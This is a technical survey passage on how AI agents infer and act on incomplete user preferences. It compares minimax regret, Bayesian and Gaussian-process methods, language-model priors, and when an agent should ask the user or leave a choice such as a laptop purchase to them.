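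The user could also give more information than a ranking. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (Corrente, Greco and Zappalà, 2024) builds on a method in which people put blank cards between ranked options to show how large the differences are. Suppose the laptop user puts no blank cards between a worthless deal and W alone, one between W and D, and two between D and P. Each step up is worth the number of blank cards plus one, so W, D and P are worth 1, 3 and 6 units. The weights of P, D and W must then be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and P alone wins. However, counting cards between single features is close to stating weights directly, which people do badly.

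### Wrong answers

The guarantee also depends on the user's answers being correct. Suppose the user's true weights are (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), so D and W together are worth 0.55 and P alone is worth 0.45. The agent asks which option the user prefers, and the user says P by mistake. The agent then eliminates all weights with p below 1/2, including the true ones. It calculates that buying P has a maximum regret of zero, but the user loses 0.10. If the true weights were nearly equal, the loss could be almost 1/3.

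Like the slacks in the earlier linear program, ε can reveal contradictory answers. If the agent maximises ε over the user's comparisons alone and gets zero or less, no function fits them all. According to Benabbou and colleagues, NEMO-II, a later version of NEMO, then discards the oldest comparisons until some function fits again. This keeps the method running, but the oldest answers are not necessarily the wrong ones. Discarding comparisons this way also can't help in the laptop example, where the mistaken answer is consistent with the user's other answers.

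A tolerance can help even when the user's answers don't contradict each other. Corrente and colleagues' card method accepts every function whose total error is close to the smallest achievable. In a simpler version for the laptop, the agent could allow each answer an error of up to 0.10 in utility. All weights with p of at least 0.45 would then be possible, including the true ones, and the maximum regret of buying P would be 0.10 instead of zero. The agent would still buy the wrong laptop, but the nonzero regret would indicate that the choice was uncertain. A larger tolerance protects against larger mistakes but leaves more pairs undecided, and the developer has to set it without knowing how often or how badly the user errs.

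## Weighing the candidates by probability

An agent that guards against the worst case gives a far-fetched set of weights as much influence as a plausible one. It can instead assign every utility function a probability, so that extreme functions remain possible but count for little. This is the Bayesian approach. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over utility functions that it holds before the user ranks anything. The user's ranking turns the prior into a posterior through Bayes' rule:

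posterior(U) ∝ (probability of this ranking if the user's utility function is U) × prior(U)

The agent then chooses the outcome with the highest expected utility, which is the outcome's average utility over the posterior.

### The laptop choice under a uniform prior

Suppose the agent initially considers all points in the laptop triangle equally likely, and the user makes no mistakes. The ranking then has probability 1 for weights with p > d > w and 0 for all others, so the posterior is uniform over the compatible region. Averaging the region's three corners gives the mean weights, (11/18, 5/18, 2/18). P alone has an expected utility of 11/18, and D and W together have 7/18, so the agent buys P alone. This choice is better with probability 3/4, and by 2/9 on average.

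If the agent buys P alone, the user loses 1/36 on average compared with the better of the two deals. If it buys D and W, the user loses 1/4 on average. P alone is also the better deal under minimax regret, but the two rules can give different answers about walking away. An agent using minimax regret leaves if walking away is worth more than 2/3, while an agent maximizing expected utility leaves if it is worth more than 11/18 (about 0.61). If walking away is worth 0.64, the minimax regret agent buys the laptop and the expected utility agent leaves.

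Because utility is linear in the weights, the expected utility of any deal equals its utility under the mean weights. For a single choice, the Bayesian agent therefore acts as if it had fitted one function with the average of all compatible weights. It can use the rest of the posterior to estimate how likely that choice is to be wrong. Averaging was also among the more accurate selection rules in Wójcik and colleagues' sorting test.

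### A different prior, a different laptop

The ranking alone gave no reason to treat areas of the triangle as probabilities, so the figure of 3/4 comes from the prior. Other priors give other answers. Suppose the prior density is proportional to (p × d × w)ᵏ. With k = 0 it is uniform, and as k rises it concentrates near equal weights, though every mix of non-zero weights remains possible. After the same error-free ranking, the results are:

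| k | Expected utility of P alone | Expected utility of D and W | Probability that P alone is better | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.611 | 0.389 | 75% | P alone |
| 1 | 0.535 | 0.465 | 56% | P alone |
| 2 | 0.4995 | 0.5005 | 43% | D and W, barely |
| 4 | 0.462 | 0.538 | 27% | D and W |

Always choosing a uniform prior doesn't avoid the problem, because a prior can be uniform in more than one way. If the prior is uniform over the weights, P alone is better with probability 3/4. If it is uniform over the two orderings of the eight deals that fit the ranking, that probability is 1/2. Drawing each weight separately between 0 and 1 and dividing each by their total also gives 1/2, although P alone still has the higher expected utility, 0.52 to 0.48.

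That small lead also depends on the scale. The calculation makes the weights sum to 1 before averaging. If the agent instead measured everything in units of the low price, P alone would always be worth 1, and D and W together would also be worth exactly 1 on average with the separately drawn weights. The user's ranking doesn't determine which scale to use.

*Preference Construction* (2025), which presents a Bayesian method for questioning a user, gives the usual defence that comparisons overwhelm the prior as they accumulate. But error-free comparisons can do this only for the differences they reveal. Suppose the user ranks all eight laptop deals and puts P alone above D and W together. The expected utility of P alone is then 0.67 under the uniform prior and 0.56 under the prior with k = 4. If walking away has a utility of 0.6, only the agent with the uniform prior buys.

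When the prior is explicit, a developer can at least try several priors and see whether the choice changes. It does in the laptop example, which is a good reason not to trust the 75 per cent figure much.

### Allowing for mistaken answers

So far the user has made no mistakes. To allow for them, the agent needs a likelihood that gives wrong answers some probability. The Bradley–Terry model does this for pairs. A user with utility function U prefers a to b with probability

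e^(U(a)/τ) / (e^(U(a)/τ) + e^(U(b)/τ))

The number τ, called the temperature, sets how error-prone the user is. The user chooses a 73 per cent of the time if it is better by τ, and 95 per cent of the time if it is better by 3τ.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings. It treats the user as picking a favourite from the whole list, then a favourite from what is left, and so on. The probability of ranking x₁ above x₂ above … above xₙ is the product, over every place k, of

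e^(U(xₖ)/τ) / (e^(U(xₖ)/τ) + … + e^(U(xₙ)/τ))

With a temperature of 0.1 and weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the user picks P first with probability 0.84 and then D over W with probability 0.73. The ranking P, D, W therefore has a probability of 0.62. Other weights give it these probabilities:

| Weights (p, d, w) | Order they imply | Probability of the ranking P, D, W |
|---|---|---|
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | P, D, W | 0.93 |
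| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | P, D, W | 0.62 |
| (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | P, D, W | 0.60 |
| (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) | P, W, D | 0.23 |
| (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) | W, D, P | 0.005 |

Weights that narrowly contradict the ranking lose some probability but remain possible, and weights that reverse it lose almost all of it. Among the compatible functions, the ranking now supports (0.67, 0.33, 0) more than (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), because a user with the second set would often rank D and W in the wrong order. This information about the size of the differences comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes on close calls. If the developer sets the wrong temperature, the agent draws the wrong conclusions about those sizes.

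The user in the earlier example, whose true weights are (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), says by mistake that P alone is better than D and W together. With a temperature of 0.1, this mistake had a 27 per cent chance, so the agent no longer rules out the true weights. Their probability relative to weights such as (0.55, 0.25, 0.20), for which the answer would have been right by the same margin, falls to about a third of its former value. One correct answer to the same question cancels the mistake, and a second makes the true weights more probable than these alternatives. As with a majority vote over repeated answers, this works only if the errors are independent.

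Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2019), in *Incremental Elicitation of Rank-Dependent Aggregation Functions based on Bayesian Linear Regression*, show how one wrong answer can lead to a poor recommendation. Their example has 101 options with scores of (0, 100), (1, 99) and so on up to (100, 0). The user gives a weight of 0.6 to an option's lower score and 0.4 to its higher score, so the best option is (50, 50), with a utility of 50. After one wrong answer, a hard-constraint method concludes that the lopsided options are best. It may then recommend (0, 100), which has a utility of 40 and is among the worst. The Bayesian method receives a wrong first answer and five correct ones, and recommends (47, 53), which has a utility of 49.4. Some of that improvement comes from the five extra answers, because the hard-constraint method was already certain after the first.

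Bourdache and colleagues also ran both methods on 50 random problems with 100 options each. When 26 per cent of the simulated answers were wrong, the Bayesian method found the best option in 25 problems and the method with hard constraints in 18, a difference that could be due to chance. The simulation also generated errors using the bell-curve noise that the Bayesian method assumes, but real users' errors may not follow that pattern.

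Choosing the right noise level seems to matter in practice. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a Bayesian film recommender that uses the Bradley–Terry model with a temperature of 0.1. During development, adding the temperature and limiting the range of the weights raised the recommender's success score from 0.29 to 0.42. The paper reports the two changes together, so the temperature's share of the gain is unknown.

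### Sampling is a different task from searching

A problem with three weights can be solved geometrically, but with sixty unknowns the agent has to draw a large sample of utility functions from the posterior and average over them.

Rejection sampling is the simplest method. *Multiple criteria hierarchy process for sorting problems under uncertainty* (2019) uses it to keep weights within set limits, drawing them evenly from all the possibilities and discarding any that fall outside the limits. In the laptop example, one draw in six fits the ranking. With ten issues in a known order of importance, only one in 3.6 million would. A program can avoid the problem in that case by sorting the weights it draws, but sorting does not work for comparisons in general.

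Hit-and-run sampling never leaves the compatible region, so it wastes no draws. It works as follows:

1. Start at any point inside the region.
2. Choose a random direction and find where a line in that direction leaves the region on each side.
3. Jump to a random point on the line between those two exits.
4. Record the point and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the sampler is at (11/18, 5/18, 2/18) and the random direction trades weight between P and D and keeps W fixed. The line leaves the region at p = 8/18, where P and D tie, and at p = 14/18, where D and W tie. The sampler draws the next value of p uniformly between these two. After many jumps, the recorded points cover the region evenly.

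Hit-and-run is a Markov chain method, in which each sample depends only on the one before. When mistakes are possible, the posterior is no longer uniform, and the chain needs a rule for moving between more and less probable weights. The common Metropolis rule always accepts a proposed step to a point with higher probability density. It accepts a step to a point with lower density with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the current one. Under the uniform prior, a chain at (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) would accept a step to (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) about 37 per cent of the time, since the ratio is 0.23/0.62.

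A firefly search would take that step only as a detour, because it aims to find one point with high fitness. The chain has to take it the right share of the time in order to visit every region in proportion to its probability. Both methods produce a set of candidate functions, but only the proportions in the chain's set can be read as probabilities. If 15 of 20 fireflies end up favouring P alone, that reflects how the swarm moved more than what the user prefers. With 10,000 independent draws from the uniform posterior, the estimated probability that P alone is better would usually be within one percentage point of 75 per cent. A Markov chain needs more draws for the same accuracy, because neighbouring samples resemble each other.

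An agent can use the sampled weights without averaging them. *PREF-XAI* (2026) ranks rules that explain a machine-learning model's decisions, based on how a user ranked a few of those rules. One version selects the single set of weights that makes the smallest gap as large as possible. Another draws many sets of weights by hit-and-run and returns every rule that comes first under at least one set. The second version would return both of the laptops on offer.

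### How often each outcome takes each place

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) summarises the sample by counting. Lahdelma and colleagues introduced it in 1998 for decisions with unknown weights. According to Dias and Vetschera's *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, the first version reported how often each option came first. A 2001 version added the rank acceptability index, which is how often an option takes each place. Under the uniform prior, P alone ranks fourth among the eight laptop deals in 75 per cent of cases, with D and W together fifth, and the two swap places in the other 25 per cent. The remaining six deals never change places.

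SMAA also reports an option's central weights, the average of all the weights that make it best. Between the two laptops on offer, these are about (0.67, 0.25, 0.08) for P alone and (0.44, 0.36, 0.19) for D and W. The agent can show the user both sets of weights and ask which looks more familiar.

An acceptability index ignores how much better one option is than another. With separately drawn weights, each of the two laptops ranks first in half of the draws, but P has the higher expected utility because it leads by a larger margin when it ranks first. SMAA suits a user who wants to see how uncertain a decision is, but an agent that has to act alone also needs the sizes of the gains and losses.

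The counts are only as good as the random functions used to produce them, and Dias and Vetschera found that a common way of generating these functions is biased. When the scores on an issue are unknown, a program can draw a random number for each level of the issue, sort the numbers and assign them in order. Suppose the laptops on the market have warranties of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 years. Their average scores will be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, because sorting spaces the levels evenly regardless of how many years separate them. The typical simulated user therefore gets three quarters of the possible benefit from the first three years, although nobody has stated a preference about warranties. If most of the levels were near ten years, the typical user would care mainly about the last few years.

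The bias can change the winner. Dias and Vetschera reanalysed a ranking of 20 national university systems on four attributes, with equal weights and no preference information from a user. When they drew 10,000 functions for each attribute with the sorting method, the United Kingdom came first in about 76 per cent of cases and Germany in 24 per cent. With a method designed to remove the bias, Germany came first in 76 per cent and the United Kingdom in 24 per cent. Most countries scored low on two of the attributes, so sorting produced curves that rose steeply and then flattened. The United Kingdom scored a little below Germany on both, but the flat part of the curve gave the two countries nearly the same value.

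The alternative method first fixes the score of a level inside the range, then repeats this in the parts on either side of it. A correction makes each new score as likely to be above the straight line between its neighbours as below it. Adding evenly spaced levels to the old method removes the bias towards one shape, but it works less well because it makes all the curves nearly straight and nearly identical. The new method also revealed more uncertainty, as 12 of the 20 countries could take at least one place that never occurred when sorting was used.

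The corrected method still assumes a prior in which curves that flatten and curves that steepen are equally common. If most people gain less from each extra year of warranty than from the one before, that prior is wrong, and a developer who knows this should generate only curves that flatten. Dias and Vetschera provide a version of the method that generates only these curves.

### Gaussian-process utility

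All these methods assume a formula with unknown numbers in it. A Gaussian process model doesn't use such a formula and treats the utilities themselves as uncertain. Each outcome's utility has a mean and a variance, and each pair of outcomes has a covariance that measures how much their utilities vary together. The developer gives similar outcomes a high covariance, so that an answer about one also changes the agent's estimate of the others.

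In *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models*, Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag apply this to an agent that bargains over ten items arranged on a line, as colours might be. Each item's covariance is 0.5 with itself, 0.3 with its neighbours, 0.2 with items two steps away, 0.1 at three steps and zero beyond that. The agent starts with the same utility estimate for every item. If the user prefers item 7 to item 2, the estimate for item 7 rises the most. The estimates for items 6 and 8 rise 60 per cent as much and the estimate for item 9 rises 40 per cent as much, while those for item 2 and its neighbours fall.

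The probability that the user prefers v to u is Φ((G(v) − G(u) − δ)/ς), where G is the uncertain utility, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and ς sets how noisy the answers are. Unlike the standard model, this one allows ties, with the user reporting no preference when the two utilities are within about δ of each other. The exact posterior is no longer a Gaussian process, so after each answer the agent replaces it with the closest Gaussian process that is easy to compute with.

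A Gaussian process has no natural scale, so Leahu and colleagues define one by counting. The utility of an item is the number of items that are no better than it, including itself, so the worst of ten items is worth 1 and the best is worth 10. An item's expected utility is then one plus the sum of its probabilities of beating each of the others. A complete ranking removes all the randomness from these values, which they consider an advantage, but only because the method assumes equal steps between neighbours. In the opening example of three deals worth 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the second deal would fall exactly halfway between the other two.

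Their experiment is a small simulated negotiation. The agent begins with a fallback of item 0, the user's least preferred, and knows nothing about either side's preferences. Before each offer it can ask the user to compare pairs of items, and each question reduces the final reward by a fixed percentage. The other party accepts an offer with a probability that rises with its own utility, and otherwise proposes an item it likes better. One version of the agent asks a question only if it expects the answer to be worth the cost. The other asks random questions and stops at random. These are the averages over 100 runs for the first version and 400 for the second:

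| Cost of each question | Chosen questions: utility | Questions asked | Random questions: utility | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.54 | 1.8 | 3.97 | 4.4 |
| 2% | 6.89 | 4.3 | 4.22 | 4.2 |
| 1% | 7.26 | 6.4 | 4.33 | 4.7 |
| Free | 7.66 | 10.0 | 4.80 | 4.1 |

An agent with the same short-sighted strategy and full knowledge of both sides would get 8. At a cost of 2 per cent, the two versions asked almost the same number of questions, but the one that chose its questions did far better. A probability model can therefore support good decisions after very few answers if it is also used to choose the questions.

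Both versions in the experiment used the same Gaussian process, so the results don't show that probabilities are better than one fitted function or minimax regret. The experiment also used only one pair of preference profiles, and it defined the user's true utilities by rank, as the model assumes. Once the agent knew the order, it therefore could not misjudge how much the user valued each item, an error that affected ANESIA.

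### Priors and answers from language models

A good prior usually comes from data on other people's choices, which a new service does not have. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, get one from a language model instead. They describe the task and the user to the model and ask it for trade-offs in everyday units, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. A program converts the answers into weights and centres a bell-curve prior on those weights. It then uses the user's choices to update the prior, with a likelihood that amounts to the first stage of Plackett–Luce.

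The method was tested on seven datasets from surveys and travel diaries covering transport, cars, beer and credit cards. On every dataset, before seeing any of a user's choices, the agent predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately with the language model's prior than with an uninformed one. The language model's prior improved the predicted probabilities about as much as data from 6 to 40 surveyed people would. It improved accuracy only as much as data from about six people at most, on all but one dataset. The prior is therefore most useful for a service's first few users.

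On most datasets, the prior was almost as good when the language model was given no information about the individual user. The prior mainly captures what people typically want, which helps with typical users but misleads the agent about unusual ones until they have made enough choices. The language model was also overconfident. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen the plausible ranges it gave about 16-fold, so they set the spread of the prior themselves. With the original ranges, the user's choices would hardly have changed the agent's estimates.

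In Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues' *LILO* (2025), the user comments freely on some results, and a language model turns the comments into pairwise preferences for a Gaussian process. Early on, one message could be more informative than 8 to 16 direct comparisons, because a comment such as "safety matters most" bears on many pairs. Asking the language model for pairwise preferences also worked better than asking it for numerical scores. But another language model simulated the users, using a written description of the true utility function. Real people are poor at stating how much each issue matters, so their comments may be less informative.

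*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* applies a similar idea to the other parties in a six-way negotiation over a sports facility. A language model extracts statements such as "this issue is important", and the agent treats each statement as more likely under hypotheses that give the issue more weight. The mean squared error of the leading agent's estimates was 159 when it combined the statements with the parties' offers, 189 with offers alone and 163 when a language model guessed the scores directly. When every party used the same method, all six agreed in 62 per cent of negotiations with the combined method, 56 per cent with offers alone and 32 per cent with direct guesses. At least five parties agreed slightly more often with offers alone (92 per cent) than with the combined method (89 per cent). The method assumes that speakers are sincere, which is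 a safer assumption about an agent's own user than about an opponent.

A language model could also read the user's choices and recommend an option by itself, without any explicit calculation. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a model with a program that applies Bayes' rule. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the user preferred. Without special training, its recommendations matched the program's about a third of the time, no better than chance. They matched 69 per cent of the time after training on the users' actual choices, and 84 per cent after training on the program's recommendations. The main tests used a model with nine billion parameters, small by current standards, so larger models may do better untrained.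 For a small model, the result favours using a program for the updating and the language model for the prior or for reading the user's comments.

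## Asking the user again or leaving the choice to them

The user could settle the laptop choice in one reply by saying whether P alone is better than D and W together. Methods such as RIGA question the user as they search, but the other approaches described so far use only the ranking they already have. Some researchers would have the agent ask for the missing comparison when the information is worth more than the burden of asking. Others doubt that the user always has a preference to report, and would have the agent leave the choice to the user.

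### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected utility the agent can reach with an answer, minus the expected utility it can reach without one. Under the uniform prior, P alone has an expected utility of 11/18, and an agent that asks nothing buys P. Suppose the agent first asks "P alone, or D and W together?" and the user always answers correctly.

- With probability 3/4 the user says P alone. The agent buys it, as it would have done anyway. In these cases P alone is worth 2/3 on average.
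- With probability 1/4 the user says D and W. The agent switches and gets 5/9 on average, where P alone would have given 4/9.

The average over both replies is 23/36, compared with 22/36 without the question, so the answer is worth 1/36, or about 0.028. All of the gain comes from the second reply, because only that reply changes the purchase. If the time and annoyance of answering would reduce the user's utility by more than 0.028, the agent shouldn't ask.

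The best question depends on the decision. If walking away is worth 0.64, an agent that asks nothing leaves without a laptop. Asking the user to choose between the two laptops is then worth 0.02. Asking whether the user would rather have P alone or walk away is worth about 0.047, more than twice as much.

Mistakes reduce these values quickly. If the user gives the wrong reply 5 per cent of the time, however far apart the deals are, the original question loses half its value. At 10 per cent it has no value, because wrongly switching to D and W loses as much utility on average as rightly switching gains. Mistakes matter less if the user makes them mainly on close calls, where the wrong choice loses little utility. Like the 75 per cent in the previous section, 1/36 depends as much on the prior as on the user.

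### Buying answers while bargaining

Baarslag and Gerding proposed in 2015 that a negotiating agent should gather preference information step by step while it bargains. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* (Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald, 2021) describes the usual way to choose the questions. For each possible question, the agent estimates how likely each reply is and how well it could bargain after receiving it. The question's value is the average of these outcomes, weighted by likelihood, minus what the agent could achieve now. The agent asks the question with the highest value and repeats the process until no question is valuable enough to justify asking. Baarslag and Kaisers took this approach in 2017, and Mohammad and Nakadai in 2019. The agent that performed so well by choosing its questions in the small Gaussian-process negotiation used a similar method.

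The calculation requires a forecast of the other party's behaviour. Asking the user to compare two deals that the seller would never accept is useless, however little the agent knows about which one the user prefers. Ninagawa and colleagues considered such a forecast difficult, if not impossible, in ANAC, where negotiations were short and agents could not learn from one negotiation to the next.

The rule is also short-sighted because it values one question at a time. Suppose a safe deal is worth 0.6, and a risky one is worth 1 if the user likes both its colour and its brand and 0 otherwise. The user has an independent 50% chance of liking each. A single "yes" raises the risky deal's expected value only to 0.5, so the agent would still take the safe one, and either question alone has no value. Asking both would be worth 0.1, since a quarter of the time the agent would gain 0.4. An agent following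 the rule never asks the first question, even if asking reduces utility by only 0.01.

The 2020 edition of ANAC put a price on questions. Each agent received a partial ranking that included the user's best and worst outcomes. It could then send the user another outcome, and the user put that outcome in its place in the ranking. Ninagawa and colleagues count a reply about a list of n outcomes as n comparisons, although a person who starts in the middle of a ten-item list needs at most four to find the right place. The agent could ask while it negotiated, and the organisers subtracted the cost of its questions from its utility. These were the five finalists:

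| Agent | Average utility | Cost of questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AhBuNe Agent | 0.662 | 0.007 | 0.655 |
| Hamming agent | 0.648 | 0 | 0.648 |
| Shine agent | 0.659 | 0.019 | 0.640 |
| AgentKT | 0.664 | 0.030 | 0.634 |
| ANGEL party | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 |

AgentKT, built by Ninagawa and colleagues, earned the highest utility but came fourth. It earned 0.016 more than Hamming agent, which asked no questions, but its own questions took 0.030 off its score. Its developers conclude that questions were not essential and that the initial rankings apparently already held enough information. That is plausible for this contest, but the winner did ask some questions, and the agents also bargained differently, so the table cannot show how much any agent's questions added to its utility.

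### How agentKT spends its questions

AgentKT asks K + 3 questions, where K is the number of issues. For each of the first K, it takes the user's best outcome and changes one issue to the value it has in the worst outcome. The user ranks the results, and the issue whose change hurts most counts as the most important. This resembles the swing method from decision analysis, except that the user compares whole deals. The agent then gives the issue in place s, counting from the least important, a weight of

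1/(2K) + (s − 1)/(K(K − 1))

Next, the agent fits the issue scores by minimising the total violation of the user's comparisons, much as the linear program for the energy market did. The last three questions are about outcomes that the agent expects to be good and is about to offer. It refits the scores after each reply.

With three issues, the formula gives weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so in the laptop example P alone ties with D and W together. The tie is especially unfortunate because the agent has just asked the user to place in the ranking the laptops that lack one of the three features: D and W, P and W, and P and D. Where the user places D and W shows whether it is better than P alone.

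When the issues are yes/no, AgentKT cannot use the user's reply to break a tie. Its equations fix the score of each issue's best value at 1 and its worst at 0, and a yes/no issue has no other values. Once the formula has set the weights, nothing is left to adjust, so the agent still has to break the tie some other way after asking the user.

When an issue has more than two values, some of its scores are free, so the fit can adjust them to the user's replies, but it still can't adjust the weights. The most important issue always gets three times the weight of the least important, which with five issues means 0.30 and 0.10, even for a user who cares almost only about price. Ninagawa and colleagues chose this as a simple baseline and report that a regression that estimates the weighted scores directly was more accurate in preliminary tests. They also suggest choosing questions by how much each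 answer is worth instead of using a fixed list.

### Questions designed by geometry

Market researchers often choose questions instead by how much each answer shrinks the region of compatible weights. In the polyhedral method that Toubia and colleagues published in 2004, the program finds the analytic centre of the region and the longest axis of an ellipsoid around it. It then looks for two products whose comparison would cut the region roughly in half across that axis. The method works well in practice, but successive cuts can be nearly parallel, and no one had proved that the region must shrink to a point.

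Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, reverse the order. They choose the cuts first and then construct questions to match:

1. Find the smallest ball that contains the region, and take its centre.
2. Choose directions at right angles to one another. With N issues there are N − 1 of them, because the weights sum to 1.
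3. For each direction, draw a cut through the centre at right angles to it. Construct two products that a user whose weights lay on the cut would find equally good.
4. Ask the user to choose between each pair, discard the weights that each answer rules out, and start again.

With N issues, each round of N − 1 questions multiplies the bound on the region's radius by √(1 − 1/(N − 1)). The guarantee weakens as the number of issues grows, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes 14 questions with three issues but 360 with ten. These are worst-case figures, and Wei and colleagues expect much faster progress in practice.

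Their worked example shows that an answer can rule out very little. A simulated user has weights of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and the program starts with the region of all possible non-negative weights. Their figures imply that the first answer leaves about 55 per cent of the region and the second still leaves about 51 per cent. The second answer removes so little because the centre of the ball lies on the edge of the region and the cut runs almost along that edge. After four answers about a fifth of the region remains, whereas four perfect halvings would have left a sixteenth. The weight on the first issue could still be anything from about 0.05 to 0.50.

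In another test, Wei and colleagues compared the two methods on a long, narrow region. The older method's first four cuts were nearly parallel, so they gave no information about one of the unknowns, although they narrowed another faster than the new method did. After 12 questions, the two methods did not differ significantly. They conclude that their method is steadier, and they report a similar result for pricing wireless headsets. The evidence that the new method is steadier is stronger than the evidence that it is faster. Both methods assume that the user never makes a mistake.

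A question can shrink the region without improving the purchase. In the laptop example, the smallest ball around the region is centred at weights of (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). The agent can cut in any direction, and if the first cut separates high price weights from low ones, the question is whether p is more than 2/3. To find out, the agent could ask whether the user prefers half the price reduction to D and W together. Under the uniform prior, P alone remains the better purchase after either reply, so the answer doesn't help with this decision, though it would help an agent that expected to buy many more things for the same user. The question also requires a laptop with half the price reduction, which real sellers may not offer.

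### When there may be no preference to find

Methods based on value of information and the geometry of cuts both assume that the user has a complete set of preferences. Bonatti, Faella and colleagues (2016) point out in *Generalized Agent-mediated Procurement Auctions* that the founders of decision theory thought it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither choose between two options nor call them equally desirable.

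Suppose a diner must choose between two dishes she has never heard of. If she is hungry enough, she may toss a coin, as she would if she liked both dishes equally. But if someone asked whether she liked them equally, she would say she couldn't know. The dishes are incomparable to her, which is different from her being indifferent between them. Decision theorists can often ignore this difference because they only need to account for what she does.

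An agent acting for someone else can't so easily ignore the difference between indifference and incomparability. If the user is indifferent between two deals, the agent can toss a coin without making her worse off, but if she can't compare them, a coin toss commits her to something she has not accepted. Bonatti and colleagues therefore let the agent defer the decision and ask the user again, in addition to choosing either deal or tossing a coin.

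An agent not knowing the user's preference is different from the user not having one. In the laptop example, the user may know which deal is better but not have said so, in which case only the agent's model is incomplete. An agent that keeps every utility function compatible with the ranked examples will find that neither laptop is necessarily preferred, but it would find the same if the user had no view.

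Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, distinguish two cases that look alike. In the first, a user has one utility function but can't tell close options apart, as when two hotel rooms differ by a few square metres. In the second, the user judges options by several utility functions that rank them differently. Benavoli et al. treat only the second case as true incomparability, because it would remain even if the user could perceive small differences between the options.

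Psychologists have another reason to doubt that users already have a finished ranking for the agent to infer. In 1971 Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a poor chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. No single ranking of the two bets explains both answers, which suggests that people work out at least part of their preference when asked, and that the form of the question affects the result. Fischer's finding that different methods elicit different weights is consistent with this, though it could also mean that some methods are inaccurate.

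Neither result shows that people have no preferences. Someone who reverses on two closely matched bets will still take €20 over €10 every time. The evidence is strongest for pairs of options that involve a trade-off, and a short ranking tends to leave those same pairs unresolved.

### An agent that hands over the choice

Bonatti and colleagues describe a traveller, Alice, choosing among many booking portals. Her preferences depend on one another. If a five-star hotel costs more than €150 a night, she prefers an 8-hour flight and a three-star hotel to a 12-hour flight and the five-star hotel. Otherwise, she prefers the reverse. She can't write all this down in advance, so she gives the agent the preferences she is sure of. The agent discards every offer that is worse than another by those preferences, and Alice chooses from the rest.

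The short list lets her use preferences she did not foresee, such as a dislike of one airport that she remembers only when she sees its name. It also limits the agent's errors, because the agent removes only offers that her own statements rule out. But the list may not be short. With the two laptops on offer, the agent would return both and save the user no work.

Deferring also affects the sellers. If the agent arbitrarily completed Alice's partial preference order and ran a standard second-price auction, the auction could require the winning seller to honour terms it never offered. Bonatti and colleagues prove that when preferences are partial, no auction for a single contract can strongly guarantee both honest bids and the best result for the buyer. The auction they propose always gives the buyer an offer that no other bid beats, but a seller may gain by bidding terms it would not want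 to supply.

Benavoli and colleagues make a more general case for deferring. In their model, an agent helping a person can carry out a new action, keep the status quo, or let the person decide between the two. If the agent is uncertain about the person's utility and the person chooses without error, deferring is never worse on average, because choosing the better option each time does at least as well as always choosing the same one. The laptop question had a positive value for the same reason. If the person makes mistakes, deferring is better only when the agent is uncertain enough.

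They also ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent saw 30 noisy comparisons and then had to decide. An agent that fitted a single utility function never deferred to the user, while agents with three different approximations of the posterior made broadly similar decisions to one another. The first result follows almost from the set-up, because an agent that treats its one fitted function as the truth expects to gain nothing from the user's error-prone reply. The result does point to a weakness in agents such as ANESIA, which have no measure of their own uncertainty and so cannot tell when to ask.

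The same paper's argument about incomplete preferences concerns what happens when a person has to choose anyway. Suppose a user judges laptops by two standards, one for work and one for leisure:

| Deal | Value for work | Value for leisure |
|---|---|---|
| P alone | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| D and W | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Under pressure to answer, the user combines the two standards, giving each about half the weight, though the exact split varies each time. If the weight on work has a standard deviation of about 0.1, the user picks P about 67 per cent of the time and D or W the rest. An agent with a standard error model would take this user for a careless person who slightly prefers P. If it then corrected for carelessness by asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer, it would become almost certain of P, even though the user's two standards still disagree.

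Benavoli and colleagues see the same fault in the training of language models, where annotators must usually pick the better of two answers and cannot say that they are unable to compare them. They would let people say so and have the agent learn several utility functions. In a demonstration with a simulated user who had two utility functions, 100 choices among 60 options were enough to recover both functions except for their scales.

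Their argument explains well why forced answers mislead an agent, but it is weaker on what the agent should do next. When options are incomparable, they show only that no other action is clearly better than deferring, not that deferring is best. In their model, a person who cannot say that the new action is better keeps the status quo, but for someone who needs a laptop this week, the status quo may be worse than either offer.

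### Why an agent might not ask

Questions take effort to answer, and too many defeat the purpose of having an agent. Few people buying a laptop would answer as many questions as Zilberstein and colleagues' participants did about heart transplants. Benavoli and colleagues find that when questions are penalised, an agent that is certain of its estimate never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes. They advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise questions. The 2020 competition did penalise them, and two of its five finalists asked none. But answering questions would still take effort without the penalty, and an agent that ignores that effort will ask too many.

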